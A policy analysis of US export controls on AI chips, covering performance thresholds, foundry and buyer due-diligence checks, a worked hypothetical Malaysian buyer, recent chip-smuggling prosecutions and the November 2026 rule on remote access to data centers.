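The WSE-3 fails only because of its total processing performance (TPP). *Stencil Computations on Cerebras Wafer-Scale Engine* (2026) explains that the chip's cores work from SRAM next to the arithmetic circuits. The combined bandwidth of this memory is more than 3,000 times the bandwidth limit, but the limit does not count SRAM.

Larger installations also have external DRAM. According to *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3* (2026), typical units hold between one and a few terabytes. The January rule leaves out DRAM that a chip reaches over a network if the exporter has already counted that traffic as "interconnect bandwidth". Counting it would make little difference, because the CS-3 communicates with its host computer over Ethernet links that each carry 12.5 gigabytes a second, and it would take 520 such links to reach the limit.

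The limit only determines how BIS reviews an application, so officials can still refuse to license a Groq chip. The chip would also have to meet the other conditions, such as having been on sale in the United States when BIS published the rule. Applicants must report a chip's TPP, DRAM bandwidth, interconnect bandwidth, DRAM capacity within the package and peak power, but not the size or speed of its on-chip memory, so officials may not get the information they need. An independent American laboratory must then test samples from each shipment to confirm the technical claims.

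BIS could ask for those two figures without changing any threshold. A limit on memory speed that included SRAM would be harder to write, because ordinary processors also have small, very fast on-chip memories. BIS would probably need to combine speed with capacity, so that the limit applied only to chips (or groups of chips) that can hold a useful part of a large model.

### Whether inference chips need control at all

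This technical gap led to a political dispute over the H20. The H20's TPP is only 15% of the H100's, but it reads its memory at 4,000 gigabytes a second, against about 3,350 for the H100. IFP estimated in 2025 that the H20 was 20% faster than the H100 at inference, which almost exactly matches the difference in memory speed. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent had ordered about 1.3 million H20s for more than $16 billion. IFP wanted BIS to stop the shipments.

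IFP argued that the distinction between training and inference no longer held. Developers now use inference to write training data for new models and in reinforcement learning, where a model attempts many problems and learns from the results. A finished model can also give better answers if it has more computing power to reason with. A country with plenty of inference chips could therefore build better models as well as run them.

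IFP also thought the H20 orders probably broke the supercomputer rule. To stay below that rule's limit, the buyers would have had to spread the chips over about 500 data centers with fewer than 2,700 each, but AI companies generally want their chips close together. The government soon told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell H20s to China.

Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, argued against such restrictions, saying that a ban sends Chinese customers to Huawei, which can spend the money on better chips, while American sales keep Chinese developers using American hardware and software. Some Trump administration officials made similar arguments, and the government reversed its position in the summer of 2025.

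IFP estimated that Huawei's best chip, the Ascend 910C, had around 60% of the H100's inference performance, and that Huawei had stockpiled enough parts to make only about a million of them. It also pointed out that Nvidia could sell every chip it could make, so making H20s for China left fewer chips for American and allied customers.

IFP's figures show that Huawei could not have replaced the H20 quickly, but not what it could do after several years with a protected home market, which was Huang's main concern. But Huang's argument is about who gains from the sales and would apply equally well to training chips, so it gives no reason to think that inference chips are harmless. IFP had the better case on that question. The government has since gone further, and the January 2026 rule allows case-by-case review of the H200, whose TPP is almost seven times the H20's.

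IFP suggested two ways to control inference chips. BIS could restrict data-center AI chips packaged with the kinds of HBM it already controls, or it could add memory speed to the measures in 3A090. The first would not cover chips from Groq and Cerebras, which don't use HBM, though those chips already fall under 3A090.a because of their TPP. The second would cover them only if "memory" included SRAM. BIS adopted a measure of memory speed in January, but used it to decide which chips would get an easier review.

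### The check at the chip factory

All this assumes the seller reports its chip's performance honestly. BIS also has a check at the foundries, the factories that make chips to other companies' designs. According to IFP, Huawei used shell companies to obtain more than two million AI chip dies (the bare pieces of silicon) from the Taiwanese foundry TSMC.

BIS's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) explains why a foundry may not notice that a chip is controlled. The designer can misstate the chip's performance. The design file may not show it clearly, and the contract may forbid the foundry to look at the file. A customer can also order a fairly modest die and have another company package it into a more powerful product. BIS had previously told foundries to watch for chips with more than 50 billion transistors and HBM, but found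 that chips with fewer transistors could also exceed the limits in 3A090.

Since January 2025, foundries and packaging companies have had to presume that logic chips made with processes of about 16 nanometers or below belong in 3A090.a and are for data centers. They could rebut this presumption in three ways:

- **The designer has BIS's trust.** BIS has "approved" the designer, or the designer counts as "authorized" because of where its headquarters is and the information it provides. According to the law firm ArentFox Schiff, it must also submit a data sheet or other statement showing that the chip's TPP and density are below the limits.
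- **The foundry packages the chip itself.** It does so outside China and other D:5 countries, and attests that the finished product has fewer than a set number of transistors, normally 30 billion.
- **An approved packaging company does the work.** That company makes the same statement about the number of transistors.

Counting transistors is useful because the foundry and the packager can check the number themselves, but it is only a rough guide to performance. Groq's first chip has 26.8 billion transistors, which is below the normal limit, but its TPP of 6,000 is above the limit in 3A090.a. Its transistor count could rebut the presumption, but the chip would still be controlled. A foundry that relied on the count alone could therefore let a controlled chip through.

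BIS's first list of approved designers had 33 names, including Nvidia, AMD, Amazon and Cerebras, but not Groq, SambaNova, d-Matrix, Tenstorrent or Etched. To join the list, designers must show BIS who owns them, and BIS considers their export record and their ability to prevent diversion. BIS intended authorized status to be temporary. Its *Extension of Authorized Integrated Circuit (IC) Designer Status and Application Deadline* (2026) gave designers until December 31, 2026 to apply for approval. After that date, an applicant can remain authorized for only 180 days.

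The November rule, BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), closed some of these routes. 이 (2026) explains in a Korean newspaper report, *美, 동남아 우회 AI칩 '패스트트랙' 닫았다…韓 파운드리·후공정 악영향 우려*, that both transistor-count routes are now unavailable if the designer is located, or its ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:1, D:4 or D:5 country or in Singapore, Malaysia, Indonesia, Thailand or Brazil. These designers can use only the route through their own status. A company with a Chinese parent can't obtain that status, so its foundry needs a licence.

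이 describes the scheme that the change is meant to stop. Chinese investors set up a company in Southeast Asia, split a powerful design into chips below the transistor limit and order them from a Korean or Taiwanese foundry. The change burdens honest designers in the same countries, especially small ones that had relied on the transistor count because they lacked approval. Korean foundries and packaging companies may also lose some business. A front company could still use the transistor count by setting up in a country outside the listed groups, as long as the foundry doesn't discover its parent company.

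## Checking who the buyer is

Once a seller knows that the export rules cover its machine, it has to find out who is buying it. It searches government lists, looks up the company's age and owners, and checks that a suitable building is ready for the equipment. These checks are simple, but much of the evidence comes from the buyer, and a dishonest buyer can prepare it in advance.

### How hard a seller has to look

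The EAR forbid a seller to go ahead with a transaction if it has "knowledge" that a violation has happened or is about to happen. Some licence requirements also depend on knowledge. For example, according to a BIS (2025) policy statement on AI training, a seller may need a licence to supply a foreign cloud company if the seller knows that the company will train models for firms headquartered in China and that the models will serve military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction.

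Knowledge here includes both certainty and awareness that something is highly probable. Officials can infer that awareness when a person disregards known facts or deliberately avoids learning them. BIS calls the avoidance "self-blinding". If a sales manager tells staff not to ask why a Malaysian customer's deposit came from Hong Kong, the seller can't later use not knowing the reason as a defense.

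BIS's general advice lets exporters rely on what a customer tells them unless they notice a red flag, a sign that something may be wrong. They must then ask the customer about it, and if the answers don't settle the matter, they must drop the sale or put the facts to BIS in a licence application. This makes a published list of red flags more important than ordinary guidance, because a seller can hardly claim to have seen nothing odd about a freight company ordering 500 AI servers when BIS has listed that situation as a red flag.

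In practice, sellers have had limited reason to worry about penalties. Exporters face criminal penalties only for willful violations, according to *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (Grunewald and Fist, 2025), a working paper for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS). BIS can impose civil penalties without proving knowledge but has reportedly been reluctant to do so. In December 2024, staff of a US Senate subcommittee recommended that BIS charge companies with "knowing" violations if they fail to look into red flags and a violation follows.

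### The checks, applied to one order

BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (May 2025) lists eleven red flags for AI chips and the machines that contain them. The table groups the red flags by the check they belong to.

| Check | Red flags |
|---|---|
| Government lists | The customer has the same address as a listed party, or a similar one |
| Age and history | The customer received no advanced AI chips before October 2022, or has received far more since |
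| Ownership | The seller can't find out where the customer or its ultimate parent has its headquarters, or the customer won't say |
| Line of business | The company has little or no presence online, or its English website differs suspiciously from the one in another language |
| Building and power | The data center can't or won't confirm that it has enough power, cooling and space |
| Intermediaries | The named recipient is a bank, mail center, freight company or unrelated retailer; the supposed end user's address is a law office, virtual office or shipping company |
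| Delivery address | The installation address is unknown; the address is a home and the order is too big for personal use; the purchaser is in a country that requires a licence |
| The buyer's own customers | A cloud company can't or won't confirm that none of its users have headquarters in China |

The guidance also recommends steps for checking new customers, especially those outside a group of countries made up mostly of US allies. In a hypothetical example, Meranti Compute, a new company in the Malaysian state of Johor, wants to buy 48 wafer-scale systems similar to Cerebras's CS-3 and rent out the computing power.

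The seller starts by searching the Consolidated Screening List, which combines the US government's lists of restricted parties. It looks up Meranti, its directors and owners, the freight company and whoever is paying, and finds no matches. However, Meranti's registered address belongs to a company-services firm that provides an address for hundreds of businesses, including one on the Entity List. That alone proves little, so the seller asks where the staff work and gets the address of a small office nearby.

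A clean search is weak evidence, because the government lists a company only after it has found a reason to. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, in 2024. It added the company to the Entity List only in November 2026, as Revell (2026) reported in *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*. A search of that list would have found nothing on Megaspeed for roughly two years after the investigation began.

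The seller then checks when Meranti was founded. BIS suggests checking whether a company dates from after October 2022, when the first controls on AI chips appeared, because smugglers may set up a company to get around them. Meranti was founded in March 2025, but plenty of honest data-center companies also date from after the controls, since the boom in demand for AI computing began at about the same time. Most new firms in this business have no earlier purchases, and most older ones have bought far more since 2022. The two red flags on history therefore apply to almost every buyer, so the seller has to judge the buyer's explanation. Meranti's founders say they used to run a web-hosting business, which the seller can confirm with that firm's customers.

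### Who owns the company

Tracing the owners matters most for the headquarters test, which requires a licence if the buyer or its ultimate parent is based in a D:5 country or Macau. The test dates from 2023, but in January 2025 the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule moved the part about the most powerful chips into a new worldwide licensing scheme. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce that scheme, which left some exporters unsure whether the headquarters test still applied to those chips. On May 31, 2026, BIS clarified that the test had applied all along and that the decision not to enforce the Diffusion Rule covers only sales to companies without a parent in D:5 or Macau (Rosenbaum and Levitt, 2026, *BIS Publishes Guidance Regarding License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items*).

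Under the May guidance, "bona fide" data-center operators can keep using and servicing machines they already have "until further notice". BIS didn't define "bona fide", so a vendor that maintains a system in a Chinese-owned building may not be able to tell whether this allowance applies.

Another rule covers buyers whose owners are on a government list, wherever those owners are based. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List's restrictions to any company in which listed parties hold at least 50%, directly or indirectly. Stakes are added together, so a buyer owned 30% by one listed company and 25% by another would fall under the rule. Before that, an unlisted subsidiary was generally not subject to the restrictions, although its parent's listing was a red flag.

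BIS suspended this ownership rule for one year on November 10, 2025, after a trade truce between the United States and China. The rule was due to return on November 10, 2026 unless BIS acted again, so a seller needs to confirm whether BIS extended the suspension before relying on the older, narrower test. Applying the 50% test anyway adds little work, because the seller already has to trace the owners for the headquarters test.

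Meranti's ownership shows how a company can pass both tests without being clearly independent. The two founders own 55% of the shares through a holding company in Singapore. An investment fund registered in the Cayman Islands and run from Shanghai owns the other 45%. The ultimate parent appears to be in Singapore, so the headquarters test doesn't require a licence. The fund's stake is below 50%, so the ownership rule wouldn't apply even if the fund belonged entirely to a company on the Entity List.

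But if the fund lent the founders the money for their shares and can take the shares if they miss a payment, the person in charge might be in Shanghai, whatever the share register shows. The seller should ask for the shareholder agreement and any loan contracts. If Meranti refuses, the seller can't be sure where the ultimate parent is, which is one of the red flags.

### The business, the building and the route

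The seller must also consider whether the order makes sense for the buyer. BIS suggests asking whether the customer will use the machines itself, keep them in stock, resell them or provide a cloud service, and requesting a copy of its business licence. Meranti says it will provide a cloud service, which fits the order, but it has six employees and none has worked with wafer-scale systems. So the seller asks for Meranti's hiring plans and signed contracts with customers. It checks those customers' identities later.

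BIS recommends that the seller get a written statement from the data center that the end user is authorized to operate there and that the site can run the equipment. It also recommends that the seller or an independent auditor visit the site. Meranti's 48 systems draw about 23 kilowatts each, or 1.1 megawatts in total before cooling. Meranti has rented a hall with 2 megawatts, which the landlord confirms in writing. But the seller's engineer visits and finds that the hall has no cooling pipes and won't be ready until June, although Meranti has asked for delivery in February.

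BIS's 2025 guidance recommends extra scrutiny for data centers that can run more than 10 megawatts of advanced servers. That is a high threshold for wafer-scale systems, since 10 megawatts could power more than 400 of them. Sixty wafers could reach the TPP threshold in the November 2026 rule, and they would need only about 1.4 megawatts. A seller of these systems should therefore look closely at much smaller sites.

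The gap between February and June matters when the seller checks the route. Meranti wants the systems sent to a freight company's warehouse in Singapore until the hall is ready, and a company in Hong Kong has offered to pay the deposit. Both might have innocent reasons, since buyers sometimes order early because they fear shortages, and investors sometimes pay suppliers directly. But together they would put 48 machines in a building that can't run them, with the deposit paid by a company that has no stated role in the deal.

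Finally, the seller checks the delivery address. A buyer without a Chinese parent used to be able to receive such a system in Malaysia without a licence. Since November 19, 2026, sellers have needed a licence for deliveries to Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia, Thailand and Brazil because BIS considers the risk of diversion there unacceptable, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). BIS will therefore review Meranti's order as well.

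At this point a careful seller would hold the order. It would ask who controls the Hong Kong payer, request the loan contracts, and insist on delivering straight to the finished hall in June. It would also ask for a signed certificate in which Meranti names the end user and every other party and promises not to pass the systems on for prohibited military uses. If the answers are good, the seller can apply for a licence. If Meranti insists on the Singapore warehouse, the seller should refuse the order or disclose the problem to BIS in its licence application.

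### How many chips get through

Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips into China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. They used a probabilistic model that extrapolates from known cases. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10% of the training computing power China acquired that year (range 1% to 40%) and about 6% of the inference computing power (range 1% to 30%).

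Six news outlets had reported large-scale smuggling, including one order of 2,400 Nvidia H100s for $120 million. Grunewald and Fist also searched three Chinese online marketplaces and found 132 listings for controlled chips. The sellers' claimed stock implied a total of around 100,000 H100s, though the researchers call these data patchy and probably unreliable. Sellers may exaggerate their stock, and several may advertise the same chips. But the journalists and the search would both have missed a large private deal that nobody advertised.

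A later criminal case suggests that the bottom of the range, 10,000 chips smuggled in 2024, is too low. US prosecutors allege that one group sent at least $510 million worth of servers to China in a few weeks of spring 2025. At $50,000 per chip, the price in the H100 order, that would be about 10,000 chips, as many as the low estimate gives for all smugglers over a whole year. The comparison is rough because the case and the estimate cover different years, and the group may have sent fewer chips, since the newer ones on sale by 2025 cost more.

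Singapore police arrested three men suspected of diverting AI servers worth $390 million, and prosecutors charged them with fraud in February 2025. The prosecutors allege that the men misled the suppliers about who would end up with the servers, which would mean the suppliers had asked who the end user was.

### The replica servers

In March 2026, American prosecutors charged three people connected with Super Micro Computer, a California server maker. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Three Charged With Conspiring To Unlawfully Divert U.S. Artificial Intelligence Technology* sets out the allegations. Yih-Shyan "Wally" Liaw co-founded the company, sat on its board and was a senior vice president. The other two were a manager in its Taiwan office and an outside broker, Ting-Wei Sun.

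According to prosecutors, the group had a company in Southeast Asia order about $2.5 billion worth of servers in 2024 and 2025. The company signed false documents naming itself as the end user. After the servers reached the company, a logistics firm put them into unmarked boxes and sent them to China.

The manufacturer later audited the servers, in August 2025. Prosecutors say the group had filled a rented warehouse with thousands of non-working replicas. Before a separate inspection by the Commerce Department, Sun and another broker allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the replicas. Security cameras recorded them doing it.

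If the allegations are true, the group used deception to pass both the end-user check and the site inspection. The manufacturer might have caught the fraud by asking the Southeast Asian company to show the servers running, because a replica can't run a program. Even a real AI server is suspicious if it has sat in a warehouse for months, because few cloud companies would buy expensive machines during a shortage and leave them in boxes.

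The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a Washington think tank, argued in *Exposure of Major Chinese-Linked Chip Smuggling Operations Shows Limits of Industry Self-Policing* (2026) that the case is evidence the industry can't police itself. That is a reasonable conclusion, though the problem doesn't seem to have been a lack of checking. The manufacturer had a compliance team, and the alleged scheme was largely an effort to fool it. The team's difficulty was that one of the people allegedly fooling it sat on the company's board. A compliance team needs some way to reach outside directors or the government when the pressure to approve a sale comes from the top.

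Sun pleaded guilty in October 2026 to conspiring to break the export laws, according to Inquisitr's *US charges Chinese executive Shuwei Shao with conspiring to send Nvidia servers* (2026). Liaw has pleaded not guilty and is awaiting trial, and the Taiwan manager is a fugitive. Super Micro said the defendants had violated its policies and that it was cooperating with the investigation.

### Megaspeed

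The case expanded to include Megaspeed on December 8, 2026, when prosecutors added a fourth defendant, a Chinese executive named Shuwei "Sam" Shao. They allege that he paid for servers on Megaspeed's behalf and helped send them to China, as Scribner (2026) reported in *DOJ alleges new Megaspeed ties to Nvidia chip smuggling scheme*. Shao allegedly used his own companies to hide that the orders came from Megaspeed. One of those companies develops parts for Chinese missiles and radar, according to The Korea Times' *US indicts three on smuggling Nvidia chips to China* (2026).

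According to Inquisitr's account of the new indictment, Super Micro's compliance staff put a hold on Megaspeed in February 2025, and Sun told Liaw that Megaspeed couldn't pass the company's checks. Liaw then allegedly asked Sun to have a Japanese company order more than 1,000 servers instead, and wrote in a text message that Megaspeed was the real buyer. To catch this, the staff would have had to look beyond the customer's name and notice that a new customer was placing the kind of order they had just stopped.

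Much less is established about Megaspeed itself. The U.S. government's *Joint Statement from Department of Commerce and Department of Justice* (2026) gives an official timeline. Commerce started its investigation in 2024 after noticing suspicious activity. In May 2025 it asked Nvidia for records of direct and indirect sales to Megaspeed, and in June Nvidia put the company on its "no sell" list. That month, BIS agents and Singaporean police visited Megaspeed and interviewed its chief executive, Alice Huang. The two departments did not publish the visit's findings. The Justice Department then took over the criminal side of the investigation.

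These steps show that officials had serious suspicions, and the Entity List decision shows that the government considers Megaspeed a risk, but none of them is a court finding that it diverted chips. Singapore's police found no offence but warned Alice Huang and barred her from returning, according to The Straits Times' *US releases details of Megaspeed probe, says investigation began in 2024* (2026). Investigations there continue. Megaspeed has said its business is lawful. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told lawmakers in December that Nvidia had found no evidence that Megaspeed diverted chips but would keep looking.

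It is also unclear which check, if any, failed at Nvidia. Super Micro stopped selling to Megaspeed about four months before Nvidia did. If sellers could tell one another which customers they had put on hold, Nvidia might have acted sooner, though antitrust law may limit such sharing.

A manager with a personal tie to a customer should have no part in deciding whether that customer passes the checks.

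### Smaller cases

The Commerce and Justice Departments reported in November that prosecutors had charged seventeen people in six chip-smuggling investigations under the Trump administration. Morrison Foerster's *Managing Export Control Risks in the AI Chip Ecosystem* summarizes three cases from 2025. The table lists what prosecutors alleged in each case and the checks that might have caught the alleged conduct.

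| Case | What prosecutors allege | Check missed or deceived |
|---|---|---|
| Operation Gatekeeper | A network exported or tried to export at least $160 million worth of chips to China and Hong Kong. Straw buyers claimed that the customers were in the United States, Taiwan or Thailand, and workers in American warehouses relabeled the chips with an invented brand. | End user and delivery address |
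| Janford Realtor | A Florida company with no real role in the chip industry ordered chips for China and wrote fake contracts with customers in Malaysia and Thailand. | Line of business and end user |
| ALX Solutions | A California company, formed 20 days after the relevant licence requirement began, named freight companies in Singapore and Malaysia as the final recipients. Money came from firms that were not receiving any goods. | Date of incorporation, intermediaries and source of payment |

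An ordinary search could have revealed warning signs in the ALX and Janford cases. The ALX defendants allegedly received about $1 million from one Chinese company, and the Janford defendants allegedly received nearly $4 million from China. A seller might investigate an order of that size less thoroughly than one for a whole data center. The Gatekeeper case was much larger. One defendant, who has pleaded guilty, received more than $50 million in transfers that originated in China.

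All three schemes used companies or warehouses in the United States. The original seller may have seen only an American customer with an American address and had no reason to think about an export licence. BIS's red flags cover domestic customers too, but a seller that checks for them only on foreign orders would miss such a buyer.

In another case involving Thailand, from March 2026, prosecutors charged three people with trying to smuggle chips through the country to China, according to NTD's *Chinese National and 2 US Citizens Charged* (2026). The new licence requirement for Thailand should make this route harder. It won't help if the buyer gives an address in a country that sellers can still export to without a licence, as the Japanese company in the Super Micro case could have done at the time.

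### Would a wafer-scale system be harder to divert?

The prosecutions described here all involve GPUs or servers that contain them, not wafer-scale systems. That is weak evidence that wafer-scale systems are safe from smuggling, because so few exist. Smugglers would need about 11,000 wafers to match the dense speed of 140,000 H100s. Cerebras reported roughly $800 million in hardware revenue from the start of 2024 to September 2026, which is far too little for it to have sold that many.

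The vendor's role in installing, tracking and maintaining its systems is a better reason to expect less smuggling. When the vendor installs a system, its engineers see the machine running at the buyer's site, so the buyer can't send it to China straight from the port and put a replica in its place. Moving it later means taking apart a liquid-cooled cluster and setting it up again without the vendor's help. The vendor also has few enough machines to track each one, and a customer that stops asking for updates and repairs would stand out.

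Demand is probably lower as well. Grunewald and Fist list Nvidia's mature software among the reasons Chinese companies want smuggled GPUs. Cerebras's systems need different software, which fewer engineers know how to use. A smuggler can also sell GPU cards a few at a time to many buyers, but a wafer works only as part of a complete system, so the smuggler would need a buyer for the whole system.

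These advantages depend on how the vendor sells. They don't apply to an inference card that a server maker buys in bulk and resells. They would also shrink if Cerebras let distributors install its systems or shipped them to warehouses. Each lost wafer would matter more than a lost GPU. A vendor that depends on a few big customers, as Cerebras does, may also find it harder to pause sales to one of them than a large server maker would.

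Suppose Meranti is a front for a company in Shanghai. It could clear up every red flag about the route by accepting delivery in June, and the seller's engineers would install 48 genuine systems in a real hall. Meranti could then leave the machines in Johor and let its backers use them over the internet. It would have little reason to move them to China, which would be difficult and would risk discovery at the first repair visit.

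## Checking whom the buyer will serve

Suppose Meranti, the Malaysian buyer, is independent but plans to rent its 48 machines to a company in Shanghai. Until November 2026, this would not usually have broken American export rules, because the machines would never enter China and the Shanghai company would never own them. Under a new rule, the seller of a large system must find out who will use the buyer's data center remotely. Proposals for cloud screening would have cloud providers collect the same information.

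### Why renting to Chinese companies was usually legal

In January 2009 BIS concluded in an advisory opinion, a written answer about how its rules apply, that the EAR do not cover supplying computing capacity through grid or cloud computing. It took the same view in 2014. Data centers could therefore give foreign customers remote access to machines that would have needed a licence for export to those customers' countries, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

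Similarly, BIS did not count it as an export when an American company let people abroad use commercial software hosted on a server in the United States, as long as they couldn't download the software and received no code, licence key or controlled technology. The EAR regulate the movement of goods, software and technology, and none of these moves when a customer sends in data and gets results back.

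Once BIS began to look at where a buyer's parent company was based, a seller needed a licence to ship an H100 to the Singapore subsidiary of a Chinese company. Under the opinions, however, the subsidiary could still rent the same chip from a Singaporean cloud company. There were exceptions, such as BIS's 2025 policy on training models for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction, but ordinary commercial customers were free to rent.

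### What section 744.24 requires

BIS calls its new control, section 744.24 of the EAR, "a logical extension of existing controls". The control is part of a 132-page rule that BIS released on November 16, 2026 and put into force three days later. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, reports that Commerce relied on a 2018 export-control law to skip the usual notice and comment. The public can still comment until January 19, 2027.

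The section controls the machines rather than declaring that renting out computing power is an export. A seller needs a licence to export, reexport or transfer a covered accelerator if it has "knowledge" that the accelerator will go into a data center that provides more than 12,000,000 TPP of computing power to companies headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in a D:5 country or Macau. Wiley concludes that the rule considerably narrows the old opinions but does not completely overturn them.

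BIS's text covers these data centers "wherever located", although Johnson places them in countries under a US arms embargo. The main targets are in third countries such as Malaysia. BIS will consider licence applications case by case.

"Knowledge" has the same broad meaning here as elsewhere in the EAR. Morrison Foerster notes that the test applies at the time of the transaction. A seller that asks sensible questions and gets believable answers should therefore be safe even if the buyer later turns out to have lied.

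The test depends on what the data center does as a whole. If a data center already rents 1,000 H100s to a Chinese internet company, a seller that knows this appears to need a licence to ship a single wafer there, even if that wafer will serve a hospital in Tokyo. A vendor of specialized accelerators therefore has to ask about the data center's other machines as well as the ones it is selling.

The section also covers later changes of use, even if the machine doesn't move, because a change of end use counts as an in-country transfer. If a data center in Osaka starts with Japanese customers and takes on a large Chinese one two years later, its owner or operator needs a licence. According to Morrison Foerster, this applies even to someone who had no part in the original sale, such as a company that bought the machines second-hand.

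A server maker also can't avoid the rule by putting an American accelerator into a foreign product. Under the *de minimis* rule, the EAR normally exempt foreign-made goods that contain only a small share of controlled American parts, but companies can't use that exemption when they know of a prohibited use under section 744.24. This matters for vendors that sell inference cards to foreign server makers, because the control still applies after the card is built into a server.

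### The exemption and the deadline

BIS exempted "commercial recommender systems", the software that online shops and social media companies use to choose which products or posts to show. It reasons that these systems do not pose the same threat to national security. A Chinese social media company can therefore rent large amounts of computing power abroad to rank videos without triggering the requirement.

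The exemption is hard to enforce, since a customer could rank videos in the evening and train a language model on the same chips overnight. The operator may notice the change in traffic, but the seller has only the buyer's description. That description would deserve extra scrutiny in an order for inference-first machines, which vendors advertise mainly for running language models.

Some data centers were already providing this much computing power to Chinese companies before BIS published the rule. To continue, they must obtain a licence within 90 days of November 19, which is by February 17, 2027. Otherwise they "face future export restrictions". A supplier should ask an existing customer about this licence before accepting another order from it.

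### The threshold in machines

Dividing the threshold by the TPP worked out earlier for each chip converts it into a number of accelerators. The rule applies above 12,000,000 TPP, so if the division gives a whole number, it takes one more accelerator to exceed the threshold.

| Accelerator | TPP each | Number that reaches 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 15,832 | 758 |
| SambaNova SN40L | 10,208 | 1,176 |
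| Groq, first generation | 6,000 | 2,000 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, as advertised | 2,000,000 | 6 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, higher dense estimate | 240,000 | 50 |
| Cerebras WSE-3, lower dense estimate | 200,000 | 60 |

A cluster of 758 H100s is far too small to train the largest models. In a year at 40% of peak speed, it would perform just under 10²⁵ operations, about a tenth of the reporting threshold in the October 2023 executive order. But it could train smaller models or run finished ones for many users. BIS says it wants to restrict both training and running advanced models.

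The threshold allows more capability in wafer-scale systems than their TPP suggests. Sixty wafers have the same TPP as 758 H100s at the lower dense estimate, but their combined on-chip memory bandwidth is 1,260 petabytes a second, about 500 times the combined memory bandwidth of the H100s. GPU operators make up much of the difference by answering many users at once, so the wafers don't serve 500 times as many people. But a Chinese company that wanted very fast answers could get much more capacity for them from wafers than from H100s before reaching the limit.

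Meranti's order could be above or below the threshold, depending on the dense figure that Cerebras hasn't published. If its 48 systems perform like the WSE-3, they have a combined TPP of 96 million at the advertised speed, eight times the threshold. At the two dense estimates, they have 9.6 million or 11.5 million, so section 744.24 wouldn't require a licence even if the company in Shanghai used all of them. BIS would still review the order because deliveries to Malaysia now need a licence, but it wouldn't if Meranti built the same hall in Osaka.

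If the Osaka hall also rents 200 H100s to Chinese customers, those chips add about 3.2 million TPP, which takes the total above the threshold on any estimate. A small installation avoids most of these difficulties. Four systems, the number Sandia installed, have at most 8 million TPP at the advertised speed.

### What the seller has to ask

BIS requires data centers, foreign foundries and chip exporters to do "robust due diligence on their customers", including checks for direct or indirect ownership or control by people in D:5 countries or Macau. Exporters already had to trace the buyer's owners for the headquarters test. When the buyer is a cloud company, the seller now needs similar information about the buyer's customers.

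A seller could reasonably ask Meranti for:

- the total TPP at the site, including machines from other vendors, and at any other sites connected to it
- the names and ultimate parents of its largest current and expected customers
- which of those customers resell capacity, and to whom
- the workload behind any claim to the recommender exemption
- its procedure for checking new customers, and who stops the service if Chinese use approaches the limit

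Resellers need particular attention because the rule also covers indirect access. If Meranti rents 60 wafers to a Singaporean company that passes them on to a company in Shanghai, the rule still applies, even though Meranti's contract is with the Singaporean company.

A customer's computing power is also easier to measure when it rents whole systems, because the operator can add up their TPP. When many customers share a model and pay by the token, someone has to decide how much of the cluster each one is using. For example, a Chinese app developer might account for 20% of the work on a 240-wafer cluster on average but 50% at its busiest hour. At the lower dense estimate, that is 9.6 million TPP on average and 24 million at the peak, and a cautious operator would count the peak.

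There is also some doubt about whether the limit applies to each Chinese customer or to all of them combined. The introduction to the rule refers to computing power for "an entity", while Morrison Foerster describes the limit in terms of "companies". A careful seller would assume that ten Chinese customers with 2 million TPP each would together exceed the limit.

### The January 2026 rule for sales to China

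BIS had already linked chip sales to the screening of cloud users in January 2026, when it allowed case-by-case review of some chip exports to China and Macau. To qualify, the exporter has to supply information about the chips' remote users. The conditions apply no matter how few chips the application covers.

The exporter must describe to BIS how the recipient checks its own customers. It must also list any intended remote users of rented computing power who are in China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela, or whose ultimate parent is based in one of those places. It must confirm that no military end user or party on the Entity List will get remote access, and describe the physical security of the recipient's site.

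According to the introduction to this rule, the recipient must limit rented access for "AI model training and inference". Because it covers inference, the rule is better suited to inference-first machines than the earlier know-your-customer proposals, which concentrated on training.

If the recipient rents out the chips, two more conditions cover the models that customers train on them. Unless BIS agrees, the recipient and its customers may not pass a model's parameters to anyone the licence doesn't name. They also may not give military or listed parties direct or indirect remote access to anything trained on the chips.

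Both conditions would be difficult to comply with. Several Chinese developers publish their models' parameters for anyone to download, and on a literal reading a developer that rents these chips would need BIS's permission to do that. A company that trains a popular chatbot on the chips would have to keep every military user off the service, although anyone can sign up with a private phone number. An American chip seller has no realistic way to check whether the company has done so.

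| | January 2026 rule | Section 744.24 |
|---|---|---|
| Sales covered | Exports of qualifying chips from the United States to China and Macau | Exports, reexports and in-country transfers to data centers in any country |
| When the customer check applies | With every application for case-by-case review | When Chinese or other D:5 companies may get more than 12,000,000 TPP |
| Customers of concern | Military and listed parties, whom the recipient must exclude; customers from eight places, whom the exporter must name | Any company with its own or its parent's headquarters in D:5 or Macau, except for recommender systems |
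| After delivery | Limits on access to the chips and to models trained on them | A new licence if the data center's use changes |

BIS expected the January rule to produce about 100 more licence applications a year and estimated that the paperwork would take 17 minutes per application, or 28.3 hours in total. Seventeen minutes may be enough to fill in the form, but it can't include tracing the owners of every remote customer.

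### How much a seller can learn about its buyer's customers

The main practical objection to both rules is that the seller has no contract with the buyer's customers and no right to inspect their records. A cloud company's customer list is also a trade secret, and a small vendor may lack the bargaining power to get it. If Amazon wanted to install leased Cerebras systems in a data center abroad, Cerebras would have to ask Amazon about its Chinese customers, and Amazon might well prefer to give a general assurance.

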